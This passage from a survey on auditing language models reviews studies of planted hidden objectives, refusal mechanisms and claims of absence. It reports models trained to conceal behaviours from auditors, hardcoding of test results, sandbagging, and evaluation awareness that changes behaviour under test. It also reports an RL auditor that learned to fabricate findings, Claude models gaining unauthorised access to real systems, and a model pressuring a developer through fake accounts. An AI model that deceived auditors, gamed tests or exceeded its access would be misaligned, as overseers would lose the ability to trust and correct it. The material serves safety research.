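Testing auditing tools on one model with one objective can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours. These include a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, scepticism about AI regulation, and hardcoding expected test results to fake solutions to impossible coding problems.

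Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. One method used only good examples, in which the model kept the secret, and the other also used bad examples, in which it gave the secret away. Models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this step, and on about 2% after training on both good and bad examples.

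The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. The agent knew from the start that the model had a planted behaviour. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone. Many of these successes involved behaviours such as flattery and self-promotion, which show up in ordinary answers. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had a second language model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside any chat. A similar tool that made the model write user messages reached 53.2%, and one that forced the first words of its answers reached 51.6%.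 When the agent had to write its own prompts for these techniques, it did no better than with conversation alone.

The researchers also tested five tools that use the model's internals: learned features, activation oracles, a simpler method that translates internal activity into likely next words, and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the model had been trained.

| The model learned the behaviour from | It learned concealment from | Change in success with internal tools |
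|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Good examples only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Good and bad examples | −3.8 points |

On the models in the last row, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. On one model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 with learned features, after features related to AI governance and criticism of regulators led it to the right hypothesis. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the prompting tools.

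No internal tool helped with models that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The tools that read internal activity were run on 50 general prompts, where the mechanism was probably inactive, so there may have been nothing to find. But when the agent had these models write user messages, the users in those messages said they worked at Anthropic. The agent could then compare how the models treated different people, and it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits in the two versions trained only on good examples.

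AuditBench also has cases in which agents had the right clue and still failed. On the model that hardcoded test results, one learned feature corresponded to the input and output format of competitive programming problems. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for hardcoding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. The relevance of such a clue is easy to see once someone has proposed the right hypothesis, but getting from the clue to the hypothesis is much harder.

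Other tools misled the agents. One form of steering meant to make models more honest often made them confess to misalignment they didn't have. The agents followed these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.

Some of these failures may be due more to the auditor than to the tools. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and much stronger ones are now available. Training can also improve it considerably. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5 on practice audits in which secret instructions caused the target's hidden behaviour. Its audit-quality score reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and the improvement carried over to AuditBench models.

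The researchers first rewarded the auditor for alarming findings or for identifying the planted behaviour, but it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better. The researchers also had to include targets with nothing planted in them, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms on such targets, since all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour.

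### Reading only what is different

Another way to search without a suspicion is to skip whatever is normal. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, use other models to define "normal". They took five open models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a shared set of 65,536 features, the "atlas", on four of them and used it to examine the fifth. They did this twice, once leaving out Mistral and once leaving out Qwen.

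The atlas splits the activity of the model under audit into two parts:

h = Dz + r

Here *h* is the new model's activity, and *z* lists how active the shared features are when the four reference models process the same text. *D* is a table of weights, fitted to the new model, that converts those features into its activity. *Dz* is the part of *h* that the reference models can account for, and *r* is the rest. Wu and Che trained a second set of features on *r* alone and looked for the hidden objective in those features.

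The researchers planted three objectives in each of the two models: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles, and advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. Intervening on the second set of features completely stopped the planted behaviour for every model and objective. On Mistral, the researchers also tried features trained on that model alone and features trained on a pair of models, but the planted objective did not rank first with either set.

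The atlas also revealed a group of features in Qwen that nobody had planted. These features, which were in the remainder, were active on text that justified emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and putting public order ahead of individual rights. Steering with them changed how often Qwen refused political requests and how often it used law-and-order arguments, but did not affect its responses to 100 unrelated prompts. This case is probably closer to a real audit than the dessert brand is, but Wu and Che had no known answer to compare it with, and they say only that Qwen differs here from the four reference models.

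The method saves a lot of reading if the dangerous mechanism is unusual. If all the reference models have the same dangerous mechanism, it could appear normal in the atlas. A mechanism also isn't suspicious just because it is in the remainder, since the atlas failed to account for 59% of the variation in Mistral's activity and 73% in Qwen's.

Other researchers compare a model with an earlier version of itself. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights and keeps only the strongest pattern in each difference. These patterns were enough to isolate planted behaviours, so the relevant change seems concentrated in a small part of the weights.

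In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap did something similar with individual neurons. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, with no need to learn features first. They tested this on three kinds of model:

- models with backdoors, which misbehave only when a particular trigger appears;
- models with emergent misalignment;
- models that had picked up a preference from apparently unrelated data, which is called subliminal learning.

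In these tests, the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons already had. If that is generally true, an auditor could often rely on existing neuron descriptions and read only the neurons that had changed.

Comparisons like these need a suitable earlier version of the model, which a developer normally has but an outside auditor may not. The comparisons also work best when the model learned the objective in a short, separate round of training. An objective that developed gradually over months of training would be mixed up with everything else the model learned in that time.

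### Are the test models too easy?

The main criticism of this research is that planted objectives leave unusually clear traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) made this case in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, finetuned on narrow subjects such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They trained the false-fact models themselves, and other researchers trained the rest.

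Their method is very simple. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model and its original version and looked only at the first five tokens. At each position *j*, they calculated the average difference in activity at the middle layer:

δ̄ⱼ = average over texts of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

This average often revealed the planted subject, even though the web texts had nothing to do with it. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added the difference to the activity of a model trained to love cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer began with a "cozy cat coffee".

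They then gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as agents that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details. The researchers suspect that the models had overfitted, learning to keep a theme slightly active all the time because every training example shared it. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

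This objection is strong against some of the results above and weaker against others. Wu and Che planted each objective by training a small add-on to the model on a single odd subject, which is close to the situation Minder and colleagues warn about. The neuron comparisons used similar test models. The objection applies less to the 2025 auditing game, because its fake documents were mixed into a larger body of text and the objective affected dozens of behaviours. Even so, the bias feature that was active in every chat looks a lot like a theme that is always slightly active.

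The AuditBench results are consistent with the criticism too. Internal tools helped most on models trained on documents about a single behaviour, and hardly at all on models whose training included an equal number of ordinary conversations. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the ordinary conversations may not explain the difference in how much the tools helped.

But AuditBench also shows that a planted behaviour isn't always easy to find. Its harder models also came from narrow training, and on those models the internal tools made the agent slightly worse. Teaching a model what a confession looks like, and not to make one, was enough to cancel the advantage these tools had on the easiest models. Minder and colleagues' tools might still have found traces in the harder models, because they compare a model with its original, which AuditBench did not do. So an auditor may miss a readable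 trace by using the wrong tool.

Auditors also struggled with planted behaviour in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors could not identify the sandbagging models from their outputs alone. A model that fails on purpose can look like a weaker model, so an auditor may see no odd habit to investigate, such as putting chocolate in soup.

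## Checking how a model refuses harmful requests

Refusals are easier to start checking than hidden objectives because the behaviour is directly observable and public collections of harmful requests are available for testing it. But a test only shows that the model refused, not why. The model may have recognised the danger, or it may have reacted to a word that often appears in dangerous requests. If it reacted to the word, it could miss the same danger when the request is phrased differently.

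"Does this model refuse properly?" is too broad to investigate, but it breaks down into narrower questions:

- Does the model recognise that a request is harmful?
- Does that recognition cause the refusal?
- Does the mechanism work for all harmful requests?

A reader can check presence claims about a single request by looking for features that represent the harm, then suppressing them to see whether the refusal depends on them. The claim that the mechanism works for all harmful requests is an absence claim, because it means there is no harmful request for which the mechanism fails, and checking it requires far more reading.

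### Bleach and ammonia

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku refuses, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, but it will write one for either product alone. Neither word is alarming by itself, so the model has to infer the danger from the combination.

Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", so the researchers traced the graph back from the word "I". Features for "bleach", "ammonia" and "cleaning" activated features for the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals. Those activated a group of "harmful request" features, which respond to many kinds of harmful or inappropriate user requests. This group then activated features for the assistant refusing, which promoted "I".

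The graph also had a side branch, in which the refusal features and the features for the assistant role suppressed features for warning the user. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training pushed Haiku so strongly towards its standard apology that it leaves out an appropriate warning.

The researchers tested this account by suppressing one group of features at a time in Haiku itself. Without the features for the dangers of mixing, activity fell along the whole refusal chain and the model wrote the advertisement. It added a warning later because the researchers had not intervened on the words of its own reply. Without the harmful-request features, the model still had the specific knowledge of the danger and wrote something closer to a public safety notice. Without the features for a conversation between a person and an assistant, it opened with a warning instead of an apology. This last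 result is the most convincing because it follows from the side branch and few people would have guessed it otherwise.

The researchers set the features to minus two or three times their normal activity, so the tests are less informative about how much each feature normally contributes, as with the Texas swap. But for this request, a handful of feature groups are enough to conclude that the model detected the harm and that this led to the refusal.

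### From one request to 200

To see whether other refusals work the same way, Lindsey and colleagues used the replacement model's global weights, which estimate how strongly features affect each other across prompts. They followed these weights backwards from a harmful-request feature to features for particular harms, such as assassination and blackmail, and forwards to refusal features in later layers.

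The researchers then drew graphs for 200 varied harmful requests from a public test set and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused and were also strongly connected in the global weights. These features fell loosely into several groups by meaning, so the mechanism seems more complicated than a single yes-or-no detector.

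The features for particular harms were mostly active in ordinary text, while the general harmful-request features were mostly active in chats. Feature sets learned only from general text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that a model learns about many separate harms from general text and that later training as an assistant connects them to a shared "harmful request" signal.

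Other work suggests that part of the connection already exists after the first stage of training, on general text. *SafeEvo* (2026) studied models that had only been through this stage and found that they refused 15% to 48% of harmful requests. In each model, the researchers found a circuit with less than 1% of the parameters that, when run alone, refused every harmful request in an unfamiliar test set. Without the circuit, the rest of the model refused none. Later training may therefore strengthen this existing mechanism.

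On its own, the perfect score shows that the circuit can produce refusals, but not that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because a circuit that refused everything would get the same score. A circuit with less than 1% of the model's parameters may also still be too large to read, since 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model is 70 million parameters.

A different weakness of the 200-request check is that it ranks features by average influence, which favors those that refusals have in common. A feature that matters only for one rare kind of harm would rank low, even if the model depended on it completely in those cases. The several dozen features describe well how Haiku typically refuses, but a reviewer can't assume they include everything that refusals depend on.

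### One direction or many

Several dozen features may sound like a lot compared with the single direction in the best-known earlier result. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average internal activity on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones at different layers and token positions, then kept whichever of the resulting directions worked best.

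Removing that one direction from a model's activity sharply reduced its refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. When the researchers added it to one model and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The direction controls whether the model refuses, but the yoga answer shows that the model can refuse even when a request is harmless. A reviewer who knows only the direction knows what refusal depends on near the end of the process, but almost nothing about how the model judged the request.

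A researcher can still start from the refusal direction and look for the earlier features that push activity along it. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses this method and describes a rough sequence in which the model first works out whether to refuse, then writes the result along the refusal direction, where later layers can use it. On a prompt about hugging, the most influential earlier feature was one for "sexual content". This answers only a narrow question, but it is useful because a developer can see what the model mistook the request for.

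Later studies found that the single direction was one of many that work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effect on refusals instead of by subtracting averages. They found whole cones of them. A cone contains every direction that can be made by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative and at least one is above zero

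Here *r* is a direction that controls refusal, the *b*s are the basic directions, at right angles to each other, and each *λ* is the amount of the matching *b* in the mixture. The researchers found cones with up to five basic directions in all the models they tested. Within one model family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that directions at right angles often aren't separate mechanisms, because removing one changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that left each other almost unchanged at every layer, and found several that still affected refusal. In a small model, removing several of these together had a larger effect than removing one. This is fairly good evidence for more than one mechanism. The researchers also say they can't rule out undiscovered regions of the model that control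 refusal, which matters for a reviewer who wants to cover all harmful requests.

Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be partly separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises a 2025 experiment in which Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it. A model could still represent a request as harmful when something had stopped it from refusing. So a reviewer who finds that a model represents a request as harmful can't assume that the model will refuse it.

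*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) helps reconcile Haiku's dozens of features with the single direction. The paper compares 11 kinds of refusal in three open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some concerned harm, and others concerned requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

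Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. At the strengths reported for Google's Gemma 2, the model refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers used. The refusals differed mainly in wording, with some directions producing moral objections and others short expressions of confusion. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) later split the refusal direction in the same model into parts that correspond to different categories.

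Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with learned features. A small core of features is active across many kinds of refusal, and many other features are each specific to a subject or style. Steering mostly acts on the core, so someone who only steers will miss the others. Removing the safety direction left many refusals of incomplete or impossible requests in place, which suggests that these refusals depend partly on something else.

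Even the core of shared features is hard to label, because some of them seemed to detect harm in one set of requests and things the model can't do in another. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, where the structure might be different.

### Whether steering uses the model's own route

A direction that changes refusals when researchers alter a model's activity along it may not be the one the model normally uses to refuse. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. They looked for two circuits connected to the refusal direction at layer 15. The first consists of the links that produce activity along that direction, and the second consists of the later links that carry its effect to the output.

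They scored a circuit by how much of a normal result it could recover:

F = (circuit only − disrupted) / (normal − disrupted)

For the links before layer 15, "normal" is the activity along the refusal direction in an ordinary run, and "disrupted" is that activity after the researchers interfere with it. "Circuit only" means the chosen links keep their normal values and everything else is disrupted. A circuit of 699 of the 260,956 candidate links scored 98.8%, where 100% is full recovery.

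In a separate test, the researchers disrupted the 3,000 highest-ranked links before layer 15. They then restored one number at each prompt token, the amount of activity along the refusal direction. The refusal score below is positive when the model is more likely than not to refuse.

| Condition, on 64 harmful requests | Average refusal score |
|---|---|
| Normal | 4.94 |
| Random sets of links disrupted | 4.55 to 4.70 |
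| The 3,000 selected links disrupted | −9.73 |
| Same, with the one number restored | 4.10 |

Restoring that number recovered 94% of the loss. So in this model, most of what the selected links contribute to the start of a refusal passes through one direction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu stress that this holds for their particular disruption, and don't claim that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

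The same method gave a messier result for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Researchers could steer sycophancy through a compact circuit, but replacing activity along the steering direction explained less than a third of the natural change in behaviour. This makes the refusal result more believable, since it shows that the method doesn't find a neat circuit every time. It also means reviewers can't assume that other safety behaviours will be as compact as refusal.

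Knowing the refusal direction in advance roughly halved the number of links needed. A circuit built in two stages around that direction needed 10,699 links to score about 86%, while a connected circuit traced directly from input to output needed 21,605 for a similar score. The links run between whole attention and MLP components, and nobody labelled them, so they show where the refusal signal travels but not what the model classified as harmful.

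### One feature and 129 questions

The clearest example of a partial explanation answering a safety question comes from Anthropic. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

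This isn't an ordinary refusal, since the model still answers. But it withholds correct information, and a reviewer would want to know how. The researchers considered three explanations:

1. The statement of harmful intent changes which answer the model treats as correct.
2. The model selects the correct answer as usual, and a later step flips it.
3. Something stops the model from selecting the correct answer in the first place.

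Earlier work had found "correct answer" features in Haiku, along with attention heads that use them to carry the chosen letter forward. With the harmful statement added, these features were still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases, which counts against the explanation that the model failed to recognize the correct answer. But the attention heads no longer reliably attended to that option, so a late switch away from the correct answer couldn't be the main cause either.

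The cause appeared to be a feature that the team called "refuse and redirect". In other text, it is active when the assistant detects harm in a request and offers something else. In the attention heads, it combined with features for harmful phrases to reduce attention. The effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The "refuse and redirect" feature had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" features, which might have seemed its likely target.

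When the researchers suppressed this one feature, accuracy rose to 93%. Applying the change only to some middle-layer attention heads gave the same result, which supports the explanation that the feature works through attention.

One feature could be enough here because the question was narrow. The two versions of each question differed only in the statement of intent, and there were only two possible answers. The researchers also knew which attention heads to look at. Most importantly, they didn't need to know how Haiku had detected the harm, because however many features contributed to that, their effect on the answer passed mostly through one place, where the researchers could test it.

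The same seems to be true of refusals more generally. Many features for particular harms feed into a smaller set of general ones, and a reviewer who wants to know what causes refusals can often concentrate on the general features. To find out which harms the model recognises, the reviewer has to examine the features for particular harms.

Goel and colleagues ran into this when they tried to work from harm detection. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct answer didn't consistently fix the problem. Making the wrong answer look more harmful raised accuracy to 81%, but it required changes at more layers, and at earlier ones. They suspect harm detection is spread over many layers. Parts of the model's activity that their features didn't capture also interacted with "refuse and redirect" in ways they couldn't fully explain.

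The study has other gaps. At 93%, about nine questions were still wrong. Haiku's base model, which hadn't been trained as an assistant, was unaffected by the harmful statements, and the researchers don't know whether the mechanism was new or already existed in another form. They found similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms or asked for help with fraud, but took only a first look at these cases. Anthropic presented the whole study as preliminary.

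### When a refusal doesn't start

All the cases so far begin with something the model did, such as refusing or choosing an answer. Safety reviewers often care more about cases where the model should have refused but didn't.

Lindsey and colleagues studied one such failure. Haiku began to comply with a harmful request that it refuses when asked directly, and started refusing only partway through its answer. The graphs for the first words showed mostly copying and grammar. They showed no strong path towards a refusal and couldn't explain why it was missing.

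The graphs include only active features, so they omit any harmful-request feature that should have been active but wasn't. Nearly all of the replacement model's features are inactive on any given prompt, usually for good reason, and there are too many for a reader to check whether each one should have been active.

The researchers made more progress by comparing the failure with an ordinary refusal of the same kind of request. They used the comparison to decide which features to look for, and found that a few harm-related ones were weakly active. They suspected that the model had recognised the subject but had not connected it to the user's request for instructions. To test this, they strengthened a feature for the two ideas together, and the model could then refuse immediately. They had to make the feature ten times as active as it was later in the same answer, so the test supports their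 explanation but does not show that the missing connection was the only cause.

Attention makes that connection, but the graphs hold attention fixed. In another test in the same case, relying only on fixed attention would have led to the wrong conclusion about what a group of features does. The features seemed to help the refusal start. When the researchers suppressed them and kept the attention patterns fixed, the model refused more directly. When they let attention respond to the change, the model kept complying.

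Newer methods can explain some attention patterns, and the multiple-choice study relied on one of these methods. They help most when the reader already knows which position the model should have attended to. That position was easy to identify in the study because there were only two answers, one of them correct. In a long conversation, the reader may not know which position to look for.

Inactive features can mislead a reader even when the model does refuse. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* searched two small open models for sets of features that refusals depend on, with a stage for features that matter in combination. Joad and colleagues also report that Prakash and colleagues (2026) found "hydra" features, which stay dormant unless earlier refusal features are suppressed. A graph of a normal refusal would leave these out, so a reader could underestimate how many safeguards the model has.

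Comparing a failed refusal with a successful one is probably the best way to investigate a known failure, but someone has to find the failure first. Lindsey and colleagues also expect different failures to have different mechanisms, so explaining one may not help much with explaining others.

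## Showing that something is not in the model

A reviewer who has explained why a model failed to refuse one request may still have to say whether the model has other such failures. A developer who releases a model is in effect claiming that it contains nothing dangerous enough to justify withholding it. The need to support claims like this is the strongest argument for exhaustive reading.

One verified example is enough to show that something is in a model, whatever the rest of the model contains. The Texas swap, for example, showed that Haiku's state features can steer its answer. But a single counterexample anywhere in the model refutes a claim of absence, such as "this model has no hidden objective". In a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the podcast host Robert Wiblin pointed out that even if researchers understood 90% of a model,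 deception could be in the other 10%, or in the last 1%.

How strongly a partial reading of a model shows that something is absent depends on what was left unread. In the Haiku model that Anthropic trained to please its graders, researchers found six features related to the hidden objective, out of 10 million. Someone who had read a random 90% of the features would have a one-in-a-million chance of missing all six. In practice, the unread part is mostly whatever the tools capture worst, so the share already read is a poor guide to the chance that something dangerous remains.

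An absence claim also covers every input the model might receive. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding partly as the ability to predict a network's behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", an ability that a presence claim about one prompt does not require.

### Does one answer require understanding everything?

A commenter on Gao's December 2025 essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, used this logic to challenge the essay's goal. The commenter considers three successively weaker versions of "full understanding".

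In the first version, a person understands the AI system well enough to answer any question about it without relying on another system. The commenter thinks this is unattainable because the world is very detailed and AI systems learn more of that detail than any person can know.

In the second case, the person only has to answer one question, has plenty of time, and can look up the relevant details. But to answer perfectly, they would still have to show that there is "no hidden structure anywhere in the AI" that makes the answer wrong. One perfect answer would therefore require as much knowledge as a complete account of the AI.

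The third version gives up on perfection and uses informal arguments that fall short of proof but are still much more reliable than pragmatic methods. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this approach, but now thinks that networks' tendency to compensate for damage makes it hard in practice. The commenter also finds it unclear why anyone would call this work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

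The second step is right about claims that something is absent but too strong for claims that something is present. Hidden structure elsewhere in Haiku could add to the Texas explanation or disprove a claim that the Texas route is the only one, but it can't change the fact that the swap produced "Sacramento". The commenter's argument therefore applies to answers that contain or imply "only", "all" or "none", as most assurances of safety do.

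None of the replies explains how anyone would rule out hidden structure. Gao responded only to a separate remark about OpenAI and Google DeepMind taking complementary approaches, and said that the essay was a personal opinion. Another commenter gave the fullest defence of ambitious work, arguing that pragmatic methods work only for a limited time because they find a signal of bad behaviour and optimise against it, which gives models an incentive to hide the signal. The commenter argued that someone who understood the cause of the behaviour could correct it directly, and that a method based on that understanding might be harder to evade. The commenter also thought there might be enough time for ambitious work, partly because AI could automate much of it.

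Another reply said this understated the danger, because a sufficiently capable model might encrypt its thoughts and pass every test. That is a worst case, and the reply gave no evidence that any model does it. Encryption would also hinder ambitious interpretability, since a reader would have to break it.

A mathematician asked whether researchers could explain a model on each small region of its possible inputs without having an explanation that holds for all of them. These local explanations could be enough for safety, but researchers would have to show that no possible input falls outside the regions, which is another claim that something is absent.

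### How a mechanism escapes a partial reading

Error nodes, the unreadable parts of the graph, are the most obvious place for a dangerous mechanism to go unnoticed. They contained most of what led Haiku to refuse the scrambled request for malicious software. A researcher explaining that refusal can report that part of the explanation is missing, but has no basis for claiming that the model has no dangerous response to scrambled text, because a dangerous mechanism in the error nodes could produce the same graph.

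Backup components can mislead researchers even about parts they have tested. Suppose two attention heads, A and B, are the whole mechanism behind a harmful behaviour. Either head can produce it alone, but B is idle while A is working. If a researcher removes A, B takes over and the behaviour continues. If the researcher then restores A and removes B, the behaviour still continues, so both heads look irrelevant.

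Researchers can try removing parts in combination, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 heads, which make about 524,000 pairs and 178 million triples. Nobody knows in advance how large a backup group is. The problem occurs even in a small model doing a simple task, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small show. The commenter on Gao's essay also mentions negative heads, which suppress the answer that other heads promote. If a researcher removes a head that promotes the answer, a negative head may suppress the answer less, so the output changes less than the removed head's importance would suggest.

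A related mistake is to think that information is gone from a model when it has only been overpowered. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda describes a well-known paper from David Bau's research group, in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked the edited model how to get to the tower, it gave directions to Rome, as if the old fact had been replaced. Nanda thinks the edit may instead have added a new record strong enough to overpower the old one. That would explain a side effect found later, in which the model could answer "Rome" when a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born.

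Nanda makes the same criticism of "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and suggests calling it "knowledge suppression". A developer might want to release an open model that has no knowledge of biological weapons. If training has only suppressed the knowledge, the model may show no sign of it in any test, but someone with full control of the model can break the suppression fairly easily. A claim that the knowledge is gone would then be false, despite the good test results.

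Mechanisms that respond only to rare inputs are even harder to find. Attribution graphs, probes and verbalisers all work on a model's activity, so they miss any mechanism that the researcher's inputs don't activate. This is probably why these tools didn't help with the AuditBench models that favoured Anthropic researchers. Reading a model's weights would avoid the problem, because the weights are the same for every input, but nobody can yet do this for a large model. In practice, reviewers try many inputs and hope they include the dangerous ones.

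### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of contexts, and a reviewer checks *n* independent contexts. The chance of finding nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, the reviewer would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

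| Clean samples | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

If a behavior shows up in a tenth of conversations, a hundred contexts without it are enough to rule it out. Ruling out a one-in-a-million trigger takes about 3 million contexts in which it doesn't appear.

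The formula holds only if the reviewer recognises every failure. If they recognise half, the bound doubles. The samples must also be independent and represent real use. A thousand small variations on one prompt may provide little more evidence than one sample.

Reviewers are more likely to find a failure if they search for it deliberately, for instance by choosing situations likely to provoke one, than if they sample at random. But if they find none, the formula no longer gives a bound on the failure rate in ordinary use. Even a very low rate doesn't show that the failure is absent. If the trigger is one particular string of eight letters, out of about 209 billion possible strings, ordinary users would almost never type it and the measured rate would be close to zero, but anyone who knew the string could trigger the failure at will.

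A search can also fail because it leaves out relevant material, as one of Anthropic's did in 2026. During cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In July, after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for the evaluation group METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

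Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

That is much better evidence than the first search, but finding all four known cases is a small test of the scan's reliability. A scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four cases when it designed the scan, so they may have been easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

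### When the model behaves differently in tests

The 3/n bound applies only to the conditions the reviewer sampled. If a model misbehaves only on inputs that show no sign of being a test, its failure rate in recognisable tests is zero, whatever its rate in real use. Passing three million such tests would then reveal no more about real use than passing a hundred.

The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment shows how far off the bound could be. A clean score on 100 honeypots would normally give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, but the rate rose as high as 8–9% when researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests. The steering may have had other effects, so the higher rate isn't an estimate of the model's behaviour in real use. Still, the clean score alone didn't justify the 3% bound for a model that doesn't recognise the test.

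This is harder to ignore in newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Claude Mythos 5.2's results in Anthropic's automated audit, where an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had affected the model's choices. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the score was high enough to mean that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice or action, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5.

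If a reviewer had 100 clean transcripts and discarded 43 of them for this reason, the bound would rise from 3% to about 5%. Even 5% could be too low, because the remaining 57 aren't a random sample. The situations most likely to elicit bad behaviour may also look most like tests. The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an outside reader can't correct the result.

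Organisations that have seen the same tests can disagree about whether a behaviour is gone from a model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports on an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models realised they were being evaluated. More tests of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter, since both explanations predict good results.

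### Proofs that make use of an explanation

A mathematical proof about a model's weights doesn't depend on how the model behaves on a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn explanations of small models into such proofs.

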